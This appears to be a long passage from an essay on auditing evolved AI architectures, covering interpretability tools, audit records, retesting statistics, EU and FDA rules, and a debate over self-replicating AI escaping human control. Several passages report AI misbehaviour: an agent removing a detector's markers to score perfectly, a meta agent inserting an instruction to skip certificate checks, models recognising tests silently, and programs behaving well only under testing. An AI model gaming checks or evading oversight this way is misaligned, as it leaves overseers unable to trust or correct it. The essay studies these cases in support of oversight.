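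It is also doubtful that evolution itself made the Picbreeder networks orderly. Woolley and Stanley had earlier used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that they were less orderly. Kumar and colleagues therefore think that searching without a fixed goal may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. Primer, EvoDeNSS and ASI-ARCH all searched for higher scores on fixed tests, so the Picbreeder result gives little reason to expect orderly networks from them.

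A more basic reason for caution is that all three systems left the weights to gradient descent. The evolved skull and its copy had the same architecture, so they differed only in their weights. If Kumar and colleagues are right about gradient descent, the networks these systems produce should be as fractured as any designed by hand.

For large language models, the argument is by analogy. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had learned more than one way to add. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, but we can't tell from its answers whether it learned a single method or several that all work. Kumar and colleagues accept that seeing many examples might lead a network to unify its methods. They suggest testing this by training on many skulls, but they did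 not run the experiment.

Recent work on larger networks is more encouraging. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examines InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer contained almost no units that researchers could interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. People had introduced those improvements to help deep layers learn, and the units became easier to interpret as a side effect. A search that selects architectures for how well they train might therefore also make them easier to understand, even if it does not select for that.

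Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and it doesn't directly contradict the study of Picbreeder. For example, one unit in a network might respond clearly to adding pencils and another to adding chickens. Each unit would be easy to interpret, but the network would still have two separate methods for addition.

### Tools built for Transformers

The code of an evolved architecture is usually short enough to read, and ablation can show which parts are useful, as it did for Primer. The code shows how information can flow through the network, but not what a trained model does with that information. Researchers study this with tools that examine a network's internal activity, many of which were developed for Transformers.

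Evolution may produce architectures that some inspection tools do not work on. For example, ASI-ARCH and the sixteen research agents both redesigned linear models, which keep a running summary of earlier tokens. A tool that shows which earlier tokens an attention head is drawing on has nothing equivalent to read in that summary.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested three other tools on Mamba and RWKV, two models of this general kind. The first reads the model's likely next word from its middle layers. The second steers the model by adding to its internal activity the average difference between examples with and without some behaviour. The third looks for the correct answer inside a model that has learned to give a wrong one. The tools mostly worked, probably because they need only the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, which these models have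 just as transformers do.

Tracing a complete mechanism requires adapting the tools further. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) looked for the mechanism a model uses to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Attention heads do this in a Transformer, but in Mamba much of the work passed through a single layer, where a short convolution moved the names one position forward. Researchers could find this mechanism after making some changes to the tools, but could not have predicted it from the Transformer's version alone.

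Both studies are from 2024, and the general problem remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that earlier work on Transformers does not address how recurrent models store and update information, or how to trace cause and effect through those updates. It also describes a problem with using activation patching on mixture-of-experts models. In activation patching, researchers replace part of a network's activity with activity from another input and observe how the output changes. In a mixture of experts, the replacement may also change which experts the later layers select, so the output changes for two reasons that are hard to tell apart.

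A mixture of experts can still be understood in other ways. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of the unit activations in such layers raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. That would leave far fewer active units to explain for any one input. In the same post, testingthewaters writes that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the same techniques work on the companies' unpublished architectures, and expects the techniques to work less well on a fully recurrent design.

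### Explaining networks that people designed

Networks designed by people are also hard to understand completely, so opacity is not unique to evolved ones. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain the mechanisms of language models completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, even though a trained model's weights and architecture stay fixed while researchers study it. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

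Anthropic had other reasons for its change besides difficulty. Lindsey writes that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so reading their output catches fewer problems. The team also increasingly has to investigate why a model did something wrong, which requires explaining one action rather than the whole network. The later study of Thompson's circuit had the same limited kind of success, since it determined whether the circuit would keep working but not how it kept time.

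*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The method trains one copy of the model to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from that description. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

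This training does not reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey considers such tools useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Because both halves start as copies of the model, the method suits language models but could not be applied in this form to an evolved image network like those from EvoDeNSS. A new language-model architecture would also need its own pair of copies, which would have to be trained before anyone could read the descriptions.

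## Auditing a system whose structure keeps changing

An auditor who can't fully explain how a network works can still test how it behaves. The result shows only that one version of the system, with particular settings, met certain criteria on a sample of inputs. Anyone who later relies on that result assumes that the system is still the same and that the tests covered what mattered.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read several days of each patient's notes and flag patients who may be getting worse. The supplier runs a search that replaces the model's attention block with a linear layer, trains the new model on the same records and ships it as an update. Average accuracy stays the same. But Allen-Zhu found linear models much worse than Transformers at recalling one fact from a long text, so the new version may miss a drug reaction that a nurse noted three days earlier. If the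 original audit used only short notes, repeating it would not reveal the problem. The change makes the old results out of date and may also mean that the audit needs different tests.

Systems that rewrite their own improvement procedure are even harder to audit. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that such changes may invalidate earlier verification, because the evaluations and safeguards governing later updates may no longer fit.

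### The records an auditor needs

Pu and colleagues write that reviewers must be able to identify what changed in each update and why the change was accepted. The table lists records that help with this and gives an example of what researchers have published.

| Record | What it can reveal | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Code differences | Which earlier tests may no longer apply | Primer: the full winning program |
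| Lineage | Where a fault began and which versions inherited it | Darwin Gödel Machine: the ancestors of its best agent |
| Random seeds | Whether someone else can repeat the run | EvoDeNSS: public code, and results from ten runs per condition |
| Fitness data | How much of the winner's lead may be luck | ASI-ARCH: scores of retained designs |
| Rejected candidates | Which faults the search tends to produce | NERO-Net: an account of networks that gave nearly every image the same answer |
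| Tests kept out of the search | Whether gains hold on new problems | Population Evolution: results on 632 unused programming problems |

Most of these examples are summaries, and an auditor would need the logs behind them. For instance, the two versions of the ASI-ARCH paper give different numbers for how many designs the team retested, and a complete log should show which is right.

Lineage is most useful once someone has found a fault. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the system whose meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself. Some benchmark tasks used self-signed certificates, which no trusted authority has verified. The meta agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect a connection against impostors. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks outside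 the benchmark, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. An auditor could find the new instruction by comparing the code, then use the lineage to identify every agent that inherited it. The benchmark scores would probably reveal neither, since skipping the checks helped the agents complete the tasks.

Rejected candidates can help an auditor estimate how many faulty ones got through. Suppose a test rejects 80 percent of the candidates with a certain fault and no others, and has rejected 40. The search probably produced about 50 faulty candidates, so about 10 passed. An auditor who saw only the candidates that passed would have no reason to suspect this.

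A random seed makes a run repeatable only if everything else stays the same. When the proposer is a language model that another company hosts, that company may update or withdraw it, so the auditor needs the prompts and the proposer's outputs as well as the seed.

The system under audit should not be able to edit any of this. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for agents that no longer invented the results of tool calls. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. The researchers could see what it had done because they had kept its code.

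In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. Records of source code are not enough, because any of these can carry a change into the next version. Without lineage records, an auditor can sometimes identify a merged model's parents from its weights, but the weights contain no trace of a deleted prompt or memory.

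### How many tests a new version needs

Suppose the audit has to show that the warning system fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this drops to 5 percent when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A system that fails one time in 1,000 or more often has at most a 5 percent chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. That many clean tests are therefore enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is lower than one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below p takes roughly 3/p clean tests, or about 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000.

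A good system can fall short of this standard by bad luck. One that fails only once in 10,000 cases still has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 tests. An auditor can decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, but then needs 4,742 tests. If a clinician takes five minutes to judge each case, even 2,995 tests take about 250 hours.

If a structural change could affect any of the system's answers, the count of clean tests starts again from zero. This is hard to combine with a search that constantly produces new versions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, every new agent tried 10 tasks and the best tried 200. Passing all 200 would show only that an agent's failure rate was below about 1.5 percent, compared with 26 percent for an agent that passed all 10. Running 2,995 tests on each of 80 versions would take 239,600 tests.

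Testing many versions also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If all 80 versions had a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about four would still pass 2,995 tests in a row. A developer who kept submitting new versions until one passed would usually succeed. To keep the chance that any of the 80 passes by luck at 5 percent, the auditor would need 7,375 clean tests of each, or 590,000 in total. The auditor also needs fresh cases, because a search that uses earlier results can adapt to the test cases.

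These calculations assume that the test cases resemble the ones the system will process in use. If the sample contained only short notes, 3,000 tests without an error would provide almost no evidence about how the system handles long notes.

### When earlier evidence still counts

Earlier test results carry over completely if a change leaves the network's outputs exactly as they were. Khemais showed that this is possible when a new branch is inserted behind a gate set to zero. The results still apply at the moment of insertion, but the next training step can change the network's behaviour. By contrast, a layer that replaces an attention block computes something different from the start.

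If the outputs do change, the supplier can measure how often. Let d be the share of cases in which the old and new versions make different decisions. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so

p_new ≤ p_old + d

The supplier could show that p_new is below 0.001 by showing that p_old and d are each below 0.0005. Each claim needs 7,376 clean tests for both to hold together with 95 percent confidence. This is more work at first, but the supplier tests the old version only once. After that, a program can compare the two versions' decisions on past cases without anyone needing to know the right answers.

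Each new version should be compared with the version that people tested, because small differences add up. Ten updates that each change 0.04 percent of decisions could together change 0.4 percent. The method suits a system that gives a yes-or-no warning much better than one that writes free text, where harmless changes of wording would count as disagreements. If the search has made the model noticeably better, the two versions will disagree often, and people will have to review those cases. The method therefore works best for changes that are meant to save computation and keep behaviour the same.

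An auditor could also give old tests partial credit. If each one counts as half a new test, 2,995 old tests reduce the number of new ones needed to 1,498. The fraction is hard to justify. A long lineage in which similar changes rarely affected the failure rate would provide some evidence, but a new kind of layer has no such history, so old tests should get almost no credit after one is added.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

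The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and tools for choosing between job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. According to Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

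In the hospital example, the purpose is the same, but the new layer probably affects compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of "software architecture" as an example of a change that may do so. That phrase could refer to the surrounding program rather than a network's layers, but Schnurr also lists architectural modifications of the model among the changes that may alter a system's risks. The supplier could reply that average accuracy has not changed, but the Act's requirements also cover robustness, and the system may have lost recall on long notes.

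The supplier might instead have planned for the change. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a system that continues to learn after its sale needs no new assessment for changes that the supplier determined and documented in advance. The July 2026 amendment changed parts of Article 43, and the page does not yet include the new wording. This exception probably doesn't cover a search that the supplier runs in its own laboratory, since the recital describes such learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The general definition is more promising, because it excludes any change foreseen in the first assessment.

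It is less clear how exact the plan must be. A supplier could name one replacement layer, the data for retraining it and the tests it must pass, and the assessor could examine all of that. If the plan allowed any design a language model might propose, the assessor would have little to examine. A grammar like the one behind EvoDeNSS falls in between, because the assessor could read every permitted choice but could not test every combination. Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment costs more at the start but avoids later ones.

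Schnurr cites EU product guidance under which a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. For the warning system, the provider could keep the description of the training data but would have to repeat the accuracy and robustness tests. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside assessor.

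Schnurr also describes cases that the rule handles badly. In one, a hospital uses an AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds afterwards. A planned update to the first system would probably not count as substantial. But it could give the second system inputs outside the range on which its supplier had validated it, even though nobody had changed the second system. General-purpose models cause a different problem. If the hospital's staff used an ordinary chatbot to read notes, and the chatbot was later given a new attention layer, there would be no initial assessment to compare the change with.

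Many small updates can also add up to a large one, as they do in an evolutionary lineage. Schnurr suggests periodic reassessments to catch this, but recommends that routine updates otherwise stay outside the regime. The project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would bear some of the cost of a stricter rule. But the recommendation also has a practical basis, because providers might put off fixing faults if every update required a new assessment.

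None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, amended the Act to set new dates after delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The second date would apply to the warning system if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

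Systems already on the market before the high-risk duties take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing the attention block in September 2028 could therefore bring the warning system under these duties for the first time, while the same replacement in July 2028 would not. This gives suppliers a reason to make large changes before the duties take effect or to put off improvements afterwards.

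### Planned changes in the United States, and audits of procedure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves planned changes to a device together with the device itself. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The device must stay within its intended use, and the planned changes should be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify.

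For the warning system, a plan might name the linear layer, require retraining on the same kinds of records, and allow release only if the new model catches at least 95 percent of deteriorating patients in a fresh sample. A plan that allowed any layer a search might find would probably be too vague. The supplier could still run a wide search, then ask the agency to authorise the best layer it found.

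This approach works well when people know in advance how a change might go wrong, but the manufacturer writes the tests before the search has produced a design. If the plan doesn't include a test on long notes, a model with poor recall could still meet every condition in it. The plan should therefore include tests of abilities that the current design has always had.

An auditor can also examine a company's procedures instead of one version of its model. If the hospital's supplier builds on another company's language model, an audit of that company's controls might show whether it retests its models after changing their structure and who can stop a release. The findings would stay relevant after a change of architecture longer than a test of one version would, because the procedure stays the same when the model changes. But the audit would give the hospital little direct evidence about the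 new attention layer, and a company can miss a fault even when it follows a sound procedure.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

All of these rules assume that a person or company decides when a new version comes into use. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 that this may not last. In their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems copy themselves in an open environment and those that copy best become more common. Experiments with simple self-copying programs have repeatedly produced cheating and parasitism under the second kind of selection.

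Müller and his colleagues think people could lose control of AI even if they start out choosing which systems reproduce, as breeders do. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk or wool, which didn't help the animals escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive its testers or escape. The group's main recommendation is central human control over the reproduction of AI, which must be "absolute and complete", according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They insist on complete control because they expect anything less to select for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

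Suppose each round of a security measure removes 99 percent of the copies of a self-replicating program, but only 98 percent of the copies of a rare variant. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies doubles every round. If the variant starts as one program in 1,000, it makes up about half the population after ten rounds.

But the same calculation shows that control does not have to be perfect. If every surviving program makes 40 copies per round, the ordinary program leaves 0.4 survivors on average and the variant 0.8, so both die out. With 80 copies, the variant leaves 1.6 and spreads. People only need to remove copies faster than any variant can make them. Smallpox vaccination, for example, eradicated a virus without reaching everyone. Requiring complete control also creates a problem for the argument, because it would mean that it is already too late for models whose weights are public,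 which anyone can copy.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected in a letter to the same journal in July. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer essay behind that letter, he argues that today's systems are domesticated. Müller and his colleagues had presented the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks used to select which agents reproduce. He considers this domestication even when many developers and users have different aims, because thousands of farmers also bred crops without central direction. He also argues that greater ability need not bring a drive to escape, since chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

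The chess example doesn't adequately support Boudry's argument. A chess program can only choose moves, whereas a coding agent can run commands and edit files, so selecting for the wrong thing can cause harm in far more ways. Choosing the benchmark also doesn't let people choose the result. The self-copying programs evolved to get around a researcher's rule by holding back only in the test environment.

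Boudry's reassurance is also conditional. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) had already accepted that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry still expects a long contest between such systems and their pursuers, like the one between computer viruses and security software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This makes extinction seem less likely, but such systems could still do a great deal of damage, and humans would not have had the many generations that a parasite's usual host has had to adapt.

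*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) says that even human breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. As the retesting figures above show, 2,995 clean tests can't rule out a disaster that happens once in 100,000 uses. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* grants that testers will probably see only surface traits, but points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. Unlike those dogs, however, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seems to have recognised when it was being tested.

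Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. The experiments are evidence that one condition for an ecosystem now exists, but they don't show a population that sustains itself and adapts while people try to remove it.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under this uncertainty. Müller and his colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle tends to leave out the harm of giving up a technology, such as the air pollution from burning fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. But the harm a rule does depends on how much it forbids. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating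 agents, which would not affect most searches, whereas central control over all AI reproduction could stop researchers from copying and modifying public models.

Rana and Singh think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to enforce until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing five properties, which the table lists for the hospital example and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

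| Property | Search for a new attention block | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies by itself | No, the supplier installs them | Partly, under a fixed outside program |
| Passes changes on to later versions | Yes | Yes |
| Has a way to produce variation | Yes | Yes |
| Faces selection | Yes, by test scores | Yes, by benchmark scores |
| Can act on its surroundings | No, it only issues warnings | Yes, it can run commands |

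Every evolutionary search has the middle three properties, so they can't separate a routine architecture search from a dangerous one. The first and last are more useful for that. Rana and Singh do not say how many properties should trigger controls, but some of their proposed conditions for release are specific: agents must not acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision, and every variant must carry a signature that its developer can revoke. An auditor could check the signature condition by comparing running copies with the signatures on record. An unsigned copy would need an immediate explanation, regardless of its test scores.
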